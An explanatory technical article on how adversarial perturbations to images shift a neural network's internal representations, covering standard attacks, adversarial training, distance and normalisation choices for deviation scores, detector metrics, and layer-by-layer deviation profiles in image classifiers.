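# Measuring how far adversarial inputs move a neural network's internal representations

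## What does it mean for an input to deviate inside a network?

An adversarial input is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. A person often cannot see the alteration, but it changes both the network's answer and the numbers the network computes on the way to that answer. Researchers can record these internal numbers for the altered photograph and for clean photographs, then calculate a deviation score, which measures how far apart the two records are. Such scores help researchers study attacks and defences, and some systems use them to catch altered inputs.

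Most of this work concerns image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list.

### One image, layer by layer

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds an offset, and replaces every negative result with zero. In symbols, layer $k$ computes $\phi_k = \max(0, W_k\,\phi_{k-1} + b_k)$, where $W_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and offsets set by training. The outputs are the layer's activations, and the full list of them for one input is the layer's representation of that input. A list of 512 activations is a vector, or a point in 512-dimensional space, so we can calculate the distance between two representations.

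Steinberg and Munro (2022), in *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, studied a ResNet-18, a small, common image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and automobile, and recorded the representation at ten checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the representation is the picture itself, which has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. The early layers expand this to 65,536 numbers. Later layers shrink it to 32,768, then 16,384, then 8,192, and a pooling step reduces it to 512. The final layer turns those 512 numbers into ten, one for each class.

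These ten raw scores are the logits. The softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, converts them into positive numbers that add up to one, usually read as probabilities. If the logit for "cat" is 6, the logit for "dog" is 4 and the rest are far below, softmax gives about 88% to cat and 12% to dog. The predicted class is the one with the largest share, and the prediction keeps no other information about the scores.

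### Small changes, wrong answers

Attacks on simpler classifiers predate modern image networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. The present field took off after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described this vulnerability in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. A group led by Biggio independently found a similar way of generating them that year.

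Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network assign $l$ to $x + r$ while keeping every pixel in its legal range. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the network's loss for $l$, which measures how badly the output misses that label. The search succeeded for every network they studied and every image they tried. They showed a set of photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, had labelled correctly but all labelled "ostrich" after changes hardly visible to the eye.

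A perturbation's direction matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. With random noise of size 1, which left the digits barely readable, the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The harmful directions are also partly shared between networks. Perturbations made for one network and scaled up to 0.1 caused a 43% error rate in another network trained on a separate half of the data, while random noise of the same size caused under 3%.

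Researchers usually measure the size of an adversarial perturbation $\delta$, the difference between the altered input and the original, with a norm. The $L_2$ norm is straight-line distance, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest value of the chosen norm that the attacker is allowed. For CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defended networks, sets the budget at 8/255 for $L_\infty$ and 0.5 for $L_2$, levels at which the picture's true label should stay the same.

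The $L_\infty$ budget lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. Changing all of them by that much gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of about 1.74, more than three times the $L_2$ budget. The $L_2$ budget instead lets an attacker change a single number by half its full range. Attacks with the same $\varepsilon$ under different norms are therefore not necessarily equally strong. Attacks can also be targeted, meaning they aim for one particular wrong class, or untargeted, meaning any wrong class counts as success.

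Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes work. If a unit computes a weighted sum of its $n$ inputs, shifting each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign always increases the sum. These increases add up, so if the weights have average magnitude $m$, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. For an image with 3,072 input values, weights of magnitude 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the sum grows by about 9.6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically change the sum by less than 0.2.

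Goodfellow and colleagues went further and argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly near a given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this claim directly and found evidence against it. Clean images and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The arithmetic still holds for a single unit, but a deep network's output does not change linearly as the input moves from the clean image to the adversarial one.

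### How attackers find a perturbation, and how training answers

The common attacks in this field use the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. Computing this gradient requires full access to the network, so this is called the white-box setting.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss: $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$, where $y$ is the correct label. Although the method is crude, one of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

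Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the image back within the allowed distance of the clean image if the step went beyond it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard strong attack. It usually starts from a random point near the clean image.

The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) searches for the smallest perturbation that works. It minimises $\|\delta\| + c\,f(x+\delta)$, where $f$ is zero or negative exactly when the attack succeeds and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. Gradient-sign methods tend to use up a fixed perturbation allowance, while this attack stops close to the minimum, so a difference between their deviation scores may reflect only a difference in the size of the input change.

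The main defence is adversarial training: generate perturbed images during training and teach the network to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimisations,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part finds the perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$ that maximizes the loss. The outer part adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss under that perturbation. In practice, an attack such as projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum, and this training usually lowers the network's accuracy on clean images.

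### Why look past the output?

Suppose an image of a cat starts with logits of 6 for cat and 4 for dog. One perturbation changes them to 4.9 and 5.0, and another changes them to 0 and 12. Accuracy counts each as one error. A third perturbation changes them to 5.1 and 5.0, which accuracy counts as no error, although it moved the logits nearly as far as the first.

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, criticize accuracy because it shows only whether an input crossed a decision boundary, the surface at which the predicted class changes. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, similarly criticize the attack success rate because it gives no insight into a network's inner workings. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust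 Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, point out that loss and accuracy exist only at the output, so researchers can't use them to compare one layer with another.

Representations exist at every layer. For each one a researcher can take the vector that the clean image produces and the vector that the altered image produces, and measure the distance between them. This is the paired deviation. Both ends of the chain are predictable. At the input the deviation is small, because the budget keeps it small. At the predicted class it is the same for every successful attack, since two different winners always differ by the same amount. The open question is what happens in between: whether the deviation builds up gradually or jumps at some particular layer. (Comparing layers also takes a correction for scale, since distances among 65,536 numbers and among 512 are not alike.)

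Szegedy and colleagues had already studied this theoretically. For each of AlexNet's eight layers, they calculated the largest factor by which the layer could stretch the distance between two inputs. The factors ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product, roughly 790,000, is an upper bound on how much the whole network can stretch that distance. They stressed that a high bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a low enough one would rule them out. Measurement is needed to find how close an attack comes to the bound. Even a large deviation at a middle layer may do no harm, because a representation can move a long way in directions that later layers ignore.

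### Deviation from what?

Measuring how far an input has deviated requires a reference point. Researchers use three different comparisons, and each gives a score with a different meaning.

A paired comparison measures an altered input against its clean original. Steinberg and Munro pass both versions of each image through the network and measure the distance between their representations at each checkpoint. Only the perturbation differs between the two versions, so any difference in the representations comes from it. This method requires the original image. Researchers have it because they made the altered image from it, but a deployed system receives only the altered image, and an operator who also had the original would have little need for a detector.

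A population comparison sets the input against a reference set of other clean inputs whose representations the operator recorded beforehand. It works both in the laboratory and in use. Unlike a paired comparison, it tests whether the input looks like normal data. Imagine a layer with just two activations, in which clean cats cluster around (0, 0) and clean dogs around (10, 0). An attack moves a cat image from (0, 0) to (10, 0). Its paired deviation is 10, but a population comparison does not flag it because it now sits in the middle of the dog cluster. Suppose a clean photograph of a cat in strange light lands at (0, 6). Its paired deviation is zero because it has not been altered, but the population comparison flags it as suspicious because it lies far from every cluster.

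Some population scores need a batch of inputs. *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (2023) compares small batches with the clean test set using centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely the pattern of similarities among the members of one set of representations matches the pattern in another. This score can't be computed for a single image, so systems that must judge inputs one at a time can't use it.

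A measure can also combine the two kinds of comparison. One that Ismalej and colleagues use checks whether an altered image's original is among its ten nearest clean neighbours. The neighbours come from a population, but the check still requires the original, so it can only be used in experiments where the original is available.

The third possibility is to compare the input with a deliberately altered copy of itself. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduce the number of colour levels in the incoming image, or smooth it, and run both versions through the network. If the two predictions differ by more than a set threshold, they treat the image as adversarial. They reason that reducing the colours will remove a finely tuned perturbation but leave a real cat recognisable. They compare outputs, but the same procedure can be applied to the representations at a hidden layer. It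 can be used on a deployed network because the operator makes the copy from the incoming image. When that image is adversarial, the copy is altered from the adversarial version, so this is not a paired comparison with the clean original, though it is easily mistaken for one. The score measures how sensitive the network's response is to the operator's alteration, and does not directly measure how far the attacker moved the image.

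### Counting errors and alarms

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Ideally, it would be the share that no permitted perturbation can cause the network to misclassify, but Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is intractable in general. Running an attack gives only an upper bound on that share, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. A weak or badly tuned attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is.

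Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen modified input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If three modified images score 5, 8 and 9, and three clean ones score 2, 4 and 6, the modified image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector that scores inputs at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

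A working detector also needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't determine. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that score above the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 5.5 catches two of the three modified images and wrongly flags one of the three clean ones. When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce many more false alarms than correct ones. If a service receives 100,000 images a day and ten are adversarial, a false-positive rate of 5% means about 5,000 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

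A benign control is a harmless alteration, such as JPEG compression or random noise, that a researcher scores alongside the adversarial one. Szegedy and colleagues' noisy digits were an early example. Croce and colleagues keep a separate ranking for common corruptions, which can occur naturally and are not designed to fool the classifier. Changing the pixels at all moves the representations somewhat, so a high score for attacked images means little without a score for harmless changes of similar size. If compressed photographs score as high as attacked ones, a detector that relies on the score will flag both.

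## How is the deviation at one layer calculated?

Let $u$ be the clean vector, which is the original input's representation at some layer, and let $v$ be the altered input's representation at the same layer. Both have $D$ activations. The paired deviation is a single number that measures how far $v$ is from $u$. Several formulas can be used to calculate it, and the choice of formula can change which of two inputs has the larger deviation.

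### Four formulas for the distance

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points:

$$d_E = \|v-u\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (v_i-u_i)^2}.$$

Euclidean distance does not account for the size of the clean activations, so a shift of 5 counts the same whether the clean vector had length 5 or 500. It also does not show how the change is spread across activations. Changing four activations by 1 each gives a distance of 2, and so does changing one activation by 2.

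Relative distance divides by the length of the clean vector:

$$d_R = \frac{\|v-u\|_2}{\|u\|_2}.$$

This corrects for the size of the activations, but ignores how far apart different clean inputs lie at that layer.

The mean squared difference divides the squared distance by the number of activations:

$$d_M = \frac{\|v-u\|_2^2}{D}.$$

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to study how perturbations grow from one layer to the next. It corrects for the width of the layer but not for the typical size of its activations. Because it squares the changes, doubling all of them quadruples the score.

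Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the two vectors:

$$d_C = 1 - \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}.$$

Cosine distance does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so two vectors that point the same way have a distance of 0 even if one is much longer than the other.

For example, a layer with two activations might have a clean vector of (3, 4), which has length 5. One attack doubles the vector to (6, 8), and another swaps its two numbers to give (4, 3).

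| Measure | (3, 4) to (6, 8) | (3, 4) to (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 5 | 1.41 |
| Relative distance | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Mean squared difference | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Cosine distance | 0 | 0.04 |

By the first three measures, the doubled vector moved much further. By cosine distance, it did not move at all.

Suppose these numbers are the logits for two classes. Doubling them keeps the second class in the lead and raises its softmax share from 73% to 88%. Swapping them puts the first class in the lead. Cosine distance is higher for the swap, which caused an error, than for the doubling, but this is partly a coincidence. A move from (3, 4) to (0, 4) has a cosine distance of 0.2, five times that of the swap, yet leaves the predicted class unchanged. None of the four formulas depends on where the decision boundary lies, so none measures how much a change harms the prediction.

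### Why raw distances can't be compared across layers

Wider layers produce larger Euclidean distances because they have more activations to sum over. If each of a layer's $D$ activations changes by $a$, the distance is $a\sqrt{D}$. With $a = 0.1$, the distance is 25.6 in an early ResNet-18 layer with 65,536 activations and about 2.3 in the pooled layer with 512. The mean squared difference is 0.01 in both layers, so using it removes this effect of width.

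Euclidean distance and mean squared difference both depend on the scale of a layer's activations. Suppose we multiply the weights and offsets of a ReLU layer (one that replaces negative results with zero) by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10. Since $\max(0, 10z) = 10\max(0, z)$, the first layer's activations become ten times larger. The smaller weights in the next layer cancel this out, so the network gives the same output for every input. But the Euclidean distance at the rescaled layer is now ten times larger, and the mean squared difference is a hundred times larger, so neither is a sound basis for comparing layers. Relative distance and cosine distance don't change under this rescaling.

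Yun and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring growth from layer to layer. They divide the mean squared difference at one layer by that at the layer before, then compare the result with the growth that harmless changes, such as cropping or flipping the image, produce at the same step. Rescaling a layer affects both figures equally, so it doesn't change the comparison. They also calculate what share of the total growth comes from the largest step, but for this they add up the growth figures without first dividing them by those for harmless changes, so rescaling a layer can change the share.

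Another way to avoid the problem is to compare only distances within the same layer. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) calculates an altered input's average distance from training examples of the correct class, of the wrong class that the attack caused the network to predict, and of all other classes. The layer's scale doesn't affect whether the input is closer to the correct class or the wrong one. But this method compares the altered input with groups of training examples rather than with the original input.

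### Dividing by the distance between clean inputs

The usual solution is to compare the shift with the distances between clean inputs' representations at that layer. This approach comes from work on a different problem, reconstructing images from their representations. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) needed to measure how closely a reconstruction's representation matched the target. They noted that a Euclidean distance of 0.1 is very large if the representations lie close together, while a distance of 100,000 may be very small if they are spread out. So they divided each distance by the average distance between the representations of their 100 test images.

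Steinberg and Munro applied the same correction to adversarial inputs. For $n$ clean images, the average distance at layer $k$ is

$$N_k = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d\big(\phi_k(x_i),\,\phi_k(x_j)\big),$$

and the normalised deviation of an altered image $x'$ from its original $x$ is

$$\tilde d_k = \frac{d\big(\phi_k(x'),\,\phi_k(x)\big)}{N_k}.$$

A value of 0.1 means that the attack moved the representation a tenth of the typical distance between the representations of two different clean images. A value of 1 means that the attack moved it about as far as replacing the image with another one would. Multiplying a layer's activations by 10 makes both the top and bottom of the fraction 10 times larger, so the score stays the same.

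This correction can reverse a ranking of layers. Suppose an attack moves an image's representation by 12 at an early layer, where clean images are 60 apart on average, and by 6 at a late layer, where they are 8 apart. The raw distance is twice as large at the early layer, but the normalised deviation is larger at the late layer, at 0.75 compared with 0.2.

The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Ismalej and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and measured the 64 activations in the last hidden layer. In networks trained against the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 16/255, this attack moved the representations by 3.36 on average. The median distance between clean images was 23.1, so the normalised deviation was about 0.145. In networks trained on a different attack, the median distance was 29.7, so the same shift would have given a normalised deviation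 of only 0.113. This median distance depends on how the network was trained, so a defence can lower the normalised deviation by spreading clean images further apart, without reducing the shift.

Researchers also differ in which distance between clean images they divide by. Steinberg and Munro use the mean over every pair of the 9,267 test images that their network classified correctly. Ismalej and colleagues use the median, which a few very distant images can't distort. Comparing an image only with others of its own class makes a larger difference. If an image moves by 8, and clean images are 20 apart overall but only 6 apart within its class, its score is 0.4 using the overall distance and 1.33 using the within-class distance.

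*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) used the within-class standard. Its attack makes an image's internal representation match that of an unrelated picture, while changing no pixel value by more than 10 steps out of 255. At a late layer, only 8% of the altered images stayed closer to their originals than the average distance between two images of the original's class. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) made a related comparison in the last convolutional layer, but measured the distance from real images of the original class instead of from the original itself. Many adversarial images again had ratios above 1. Neither result shows that the altered images moved further than the typical distance between clean images of all classes, which may be considerably larger.

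### Dividing by the length of the clean vector

Relative distance needs no other images, so it takes less computation. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, used a version of it to track perturbations through the layers of an image classifier. They measured both the shift and the clean vector with the $L_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values. This norm gives four changes of 1 a higher score than one change of 2, whereas Euclidean distance scores them equally.

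Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, use the Euclidean version on a network that sorts computer traffic into normal and malicious. They call it the layer vulnerability score and average it over a batch of $B$ inputs:

$$\mathrm{LVS}^{(k)} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{\|\phi_k(x_i')-\phi_k(x_i)\|_2}{\|\phi_k(x_i)\|_2 + 10^{-8}}.$$

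The tiny constant prevents division by zero, but an input that barely activates a layer can still dominate the average. Suppose two inputs each move by 1, and their clean vectors have lengths 0.1 and 10. Their relative distances are 10 and 0.1, which average to 5.05. Dividing the average shift by the average length would instead give about 0.2.

Relative distance has a more serious weakness when all the clean vectors share a large common part, which can easily happen after ReLU because no activation is negative. For example, three clean inputs might have the representations (100, 1), (100, 3) and (100, 5) at some layer. The first activation is always 100, so only the second distinguishes the inputs. If an attack moves the first input to (100, 3), the same representation as the second input, the relative distance is 0.02, which looks negligible. But the average distance between the clean inputs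 is 2.67, so the normalised deviation is 0.75.

Raw cosine distance has the same problem and gives this move a score of about 0.0002. When Steinberg and Munro use cosine, they divide by the average cosine distance between the clean inputs, which raises the score to about 0.5. The choice between relative distance and normalised deviation matters much less when clean vectors share no common part. In a layer with many activations, unrelated vectors of equal length are then nearly at right angles, about 1.41 times their length apart, so the two measures differ only by that factor.

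Nasir and colleagues use their score to decide which of two hidden layers is more vulnerable. Over 20 rounds of training, layer 1's score falls from 0.156 to 0.125, and layer 2's from 0.172 to 0.114. Layer 2 therefore starts with the higher score and ends with the lower one, although they describe layer 1 as consistently more vulnerable. The gaps are so small that dividing by the distance between clean inputs could well change which layer scores higher.

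Nasir and colleagues' explanation for the falling scores is also doubtful. They meant to penalise each layer's score by multiplying it by an adjustable weight and adding the result to the training loss. But both weights started at 1 and fell steadily to about −19. When the weight is negative, a higher score lowers the loss, so this term worked against the defence for most of the training. The improvement probably came from other parts of the loss, one of which directly penalises the shift at layer 2 and may explain why that layer's score fell further. They also propose flagging incoming traffic when its score passes a threshold, but this paired score can't be calculated for live traffic.

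### Choices that change the result

The same formula can give different scores for the same network depending on whether the representation is recorded before or after a ReLU. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which removes any differences between them. If an attack changes a layer's values from (2, −5) to (2, −1), the Euclidean distance is 4 before ReLU and 0 after it. ReLU cannot increase a Euclidean distance, but it also shrinks the distances between clean inputs, so the normalised deviation can rise or fall. Most of Steinberg and Munro's checkpoints come after a ReLU, but the one that records the logits does not, which may contribute to the dip in average deviation they found there.

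Image classifiers also have a grid of activations for each feature, which shows where in the picture the feature appears. The last layer of such grids in Steinberg and Munro's network has 512 of them, each 4 by 4. A researcher can flatten them into one list of 8,192 numbers, or pool them by averaging each grid, which leaves 512 numbers. Suppose a feature moves to the neighbouring position, changing a 2-by-2 grid from (4, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 4, 0, 0). The flattened distance is 5.66, but the pooled distance is 0 because both grids average 1. Flattened scores therefore rise with harmless shifts of the picture as well as with attacks, while pooled scores are unaffected by any change that only moves features around.

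Some researchers compress the representation before measuring it. Ismalej and colleagues report raw distances, but take their main scores from a three-dimensional map made with M-PHATE, a method for visualizing high-dimensional data. To build the map, they link each altered image to its original, and the strength of the link depends on the distance between the two relative to the average distance across all pairs. If an attack tripled every paired distance, the link strengths would stay the same. Distances on the map therefore depend on how the researchers built it as well as on what the network did.

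The size of the input change also matters, and the stated budget may not reflect it. At a nominal budget of 8/255, the fast gradient sign method changed Ismalej and colleagues' images by an average of 0.67 in the $L_2$ norm. Their $L_\infty$ attack, which scales the whole gradient so that only its largest entry reaches the limit, changed them by 0.16. Rounding can also alter the input. Steinberg and Munro rounded most of their attacked images to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, but not the Carlini and Wagner images, because rounding would essentially have undone that attack.

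Very different sets of scores can have the same average. If nine images have a normalised deviation of 0.1 and a tenth has 5.1, the mean is 0.6, the same as if all ten had a deviation of 0.6. Instead of averaging, Steinberg and Munro use violin plots, which show the whole distribution of scores at each checkpoint.

### All inputs, or only successful attacks?

Steinberg and Munro score an image only if the attack caused the network to misclassify it. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on 7,710 of 9,267 images. The basic iterative method, which repeats the same kind of step several times, succeeded on 9,240, and the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on all of them. The three sets of scores therefore come from slightly different images, and the fast gradient sign set leaves out those that were hardest to attack.

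The effect is easiest to see at the last checkpoint, which records only the predicted class, as a 1 for that class and a 0 for each of the other nine. Any two images with different predicted classes are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. With ten equally common classes, nine out of ten random pairs of clean images have different predicted classes, so the average clean distance is $0.9\sqrt{2}$. Every successful attack changes the predicted class and thus has a normalised deviation of about 1.11. A failed attack has a deviation of 0, so including the failed gradient-sign attacks would lower the average to about 0.92.

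Ismalej and colleagues average the deviation over all 1,000 test images, whether or not the attack worked. Under the fast gradient sign method at 8/255, their undefended networks still classified 66% of the images correctly, so the attack failed on most of the images in that average.

Averaging over all images instead of only successful attacks can reverse a comparison between two networks. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80 of 100 images against network A and on 10 of 100 against network B. Successful attacks move the representation by 1.0 in A and 1.4 in B, and failed attacks move it by 0.2 in both. The average over all images is 0.84 for A and 0.32 for B, so B looks much more stable. The average over successful attacks is 1.0 for A and 1.4 for B, so B looks worse. Averaging over all images measures how much the attack disturbs each network overall. Averaging over successful attacks measures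 how far the representation moves when the attack works, but doesn't reflect how rarely it works against B.

### A procedure for measuring normalised deviation

1. Choose the layers. For each one, note whether the recording point comes before or after the activation function, and whether the feature grids are flattened or pooled.
2. Select clean test images that the network classifies correctly, and attack each of them. Clip and round the altered images as the real system would, then measure how much the pixels actually changed.
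3. Run each image and its altered version through the network, and calculate the distance between their representations at every chosen layer. Use Euclidean distance and cosine distance, since they can disagree.
4. At each layer, calculate the average distance between pairs of clean images, separately for each measure. A sample of 1,000 images gives 499,500 pairs.
5. Divide each distance from step 3 by the matching average from step 4.
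6. Repeat steps 3 and 5 with a benign control, such as random noise with the same $L_2$ norm as the attack, and keep the averages from step 4.
7. Report the median and the spread at each layer, with separate figures for successful and failed attacks and the number of images in each group. To compare several attacks, also report the scores for the images on which all of them succeeded.

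## How does the deviation change from early layers to late ones?

A deviation profile lists the normalised deviation at every layer, from first to last. In most image classifiers that researchers have examined, the deviation rises with depth. How steeply it rises, and at which layers, depends on the network, the distance measure and the attacker's goal.

### How far can a layer stretch a difference?

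A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If layer $k$ has the constant $L_k$, then every pair of inputs satisfies

$$\|\phi_k(x')-\phi_k(x)\|_2 \le L_k\,\|\phi_{k-1}(x')-\phi_{k-1}(x)\|_2.$$

ReLU can't increase the distance between two vectors, so if a layer multiplies by a matrix $W_k$ and then applies ReLU, its Lipschitz constant is at most the largest factor by which $W_k$ can lengthen a vector.

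Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so the bounds multiply. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each can stretch a difference by at most $1.5^{10}$, or about 57.7. A perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of 0.5 at the input could then grow to at most 28.8. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied layer bounds in the same way to get their bound of roughly 790,000 for AlexNet.

Real perturbations usually stay far below such a bound. Each layer stretches some directions more than others, and a perturbation reaches the bound only if it enters every layer along the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first activation and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4. But together they return every non-negative vector unchanged, so the pair's actual Lipschitz constant is 1.

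The constant also covers every possible pair of inputs, including ones that look nothing like a photograph. Near a real photograph, many ReLU units output zero for both the clean and the altered version, so they add nothing to the distance. Small gaps between the bound and the actual stretch at each layer also compound. If each of the ten layers stretches the perturbation by 1.2 instead of 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 6.2 in total, roughly a ninth of the bound.

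These bounds apply to raw distances. The normalised deviation $\tilde d_k$ divides the raw distance $d_k$ by the average distance $N_k$ between clean images, so its growth from one layer to the next is

$$\frac{\tilde d_{k+1}}{\tilde d_k}=\frac{d_{k+1}/d_k}{N_{k+1}/N_k}.$$

The normalised deviation rises whenever a layer stretches the perturbation by a larger factor than it stretches the typical difference between clean images. It can rise even when the layer stretches neither. For example, it doubles if the layer halves the distances between clean images and leaves the perturbation's length unchanged.

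### Adversarial perturbations and random noise

Any change to the pixels will spread through the network, so the deviation could grow in later layers for all small changes, not just adversarial ones. To check this, researchers have to send random noise of the same size through the same layers.

Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, did this and also worked out why the two behave differently. For a small change $\delta$ at a layer's input, the change at its output is approximately $J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of the layer's slopes at that input. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits the input space into perpendicular directions, each with its own stretch factor $\sigma_i$, called a singular value. If $\alpha_i$ is the part of $\delta$ that lies along direction $i$, the output change has length

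$$\|J\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \alpha_i^2\sigma_i^2}.$$

A layer with 100 such directions might have a stretch factor of 3 in one direction and 1 in the other 99. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over all the directions would then grow to only 1.04, while one of the same length entirely along the first direction would grow to 3. Random noise is nearly always spread evenly, but an attacker who follows the gradient of the loss tends to find the directions with large stretch factors.

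Rothauge and colleagues analysed two residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each unit in such a network adds a correction to its input. Most of a typical unit's singular values were 1, which means that the unit preserved length in most directions, and the singular values varied little between images. A few singular values were very large across a whole stage of the network, which contains many units in a row.

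They then perturbed each of ten images with the fast gradient sign method and, separately, with uniform random noise scaled to the same size. They tracked both perturbations through a ResNet-110, which has three stages of 18 units each, and corrected the distances for layer width. In the first two stages, both perturbations mostly grew, the adversarial one faster. In the third stage, the random noise shrank, while the adversarial perturbation jumped near the end.

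The jump occurred because the adversarial perturbation lined up with the most-stretched direction far more closely at the final unit than anywhere earlier in the network, as the projections $\alpha_i$ show. The random noise did not line up like this. The jump was surprising at first because the last units have fewer stretch factors above 1 than earlier ones, and so fewer directions in which anything can grow. The weaker alignment before the final unit also helps explain why a product of Lipschitz constants overestimates the growth so badly.

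Rothauge and colleagues tested only ten images and one attack, and they did not divide the deviation by the distance between clean images. The last layers of a classifier separate the classes, so clean images may well move apart there too, and the jump in normalised deviation could be smaller than the jump they plotted.

Liao and colleagues had seen a similar contrast two years earlier in Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. They averaged the relative distance at each layer over 30 attacked images and compared it with the distance that Gaussian noise produced. At the top layer, the adversarial deviation was much larger than the deviation from noise. They called the growth of the adversarial deviation through the layers the error amplification effect. They do not state that the noise was the same size as the attack, so their comparison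 is less strict than the one by Rothauge and colleagues.

They also trained a denoiser, a network that repairs attacked images, to match the clean pixels as closely as possible. On attacks with a budget of 16/255 that did not take the denoiser into account, it cut the average pixel distance from the original by more than 60%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. The small remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer, and by the top layer the deviation was close to that of the attacked images before denoising.

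By contrast, when Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser to match the clean image's logits, its repaired images were further from the originals in pixels than the attacked images were. Their deviation at the top layer was nevertheless close to that of random noise, and the classifier labelled 69.2% of them correctly. The size of a change at the input is therefore a poor guide to its size at the output.

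*Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) also reports that the disturbance from an attack grows layer by layer, while Gaussian noise seemed to affect mainly the lowest layers. Although the overall trend under attack was upward, the paper's score rose at ReLU layers and fell at convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. ReLU can't make a difference larger, so the rise at those layers probably occurs because the score is a ratio. ReLU would have to shrink the denominator proportionally more than the numerator.

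### Measured profiles

Steinberg and Munro measured normalised deviation at ten checkpoints through a ResNet-18, using 9,267 CIFAR-10 images and three attacks. The fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method each had a budget of 3/255, and the Carlini and Wagner attack used the $L_2$ norm. For all three attacks, the average normalised deviation mostly rose with depth, and Euclidean and cosine distance gave similar profiles.

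The exception was the logits, where the average was lower than at the pooled layer just before. Steinberg and Munro do not test an explanation. The missing ReLU at this checkpoint is one plausible cause, and there are two others. The final linear layer turns 512 numbers into ten, so at least 502 independent directions of change have no effect on the logits, and any part of the shift along them disappears. Training also pushes the logits of different classes apart, which raises the average clean distance in the denominator.

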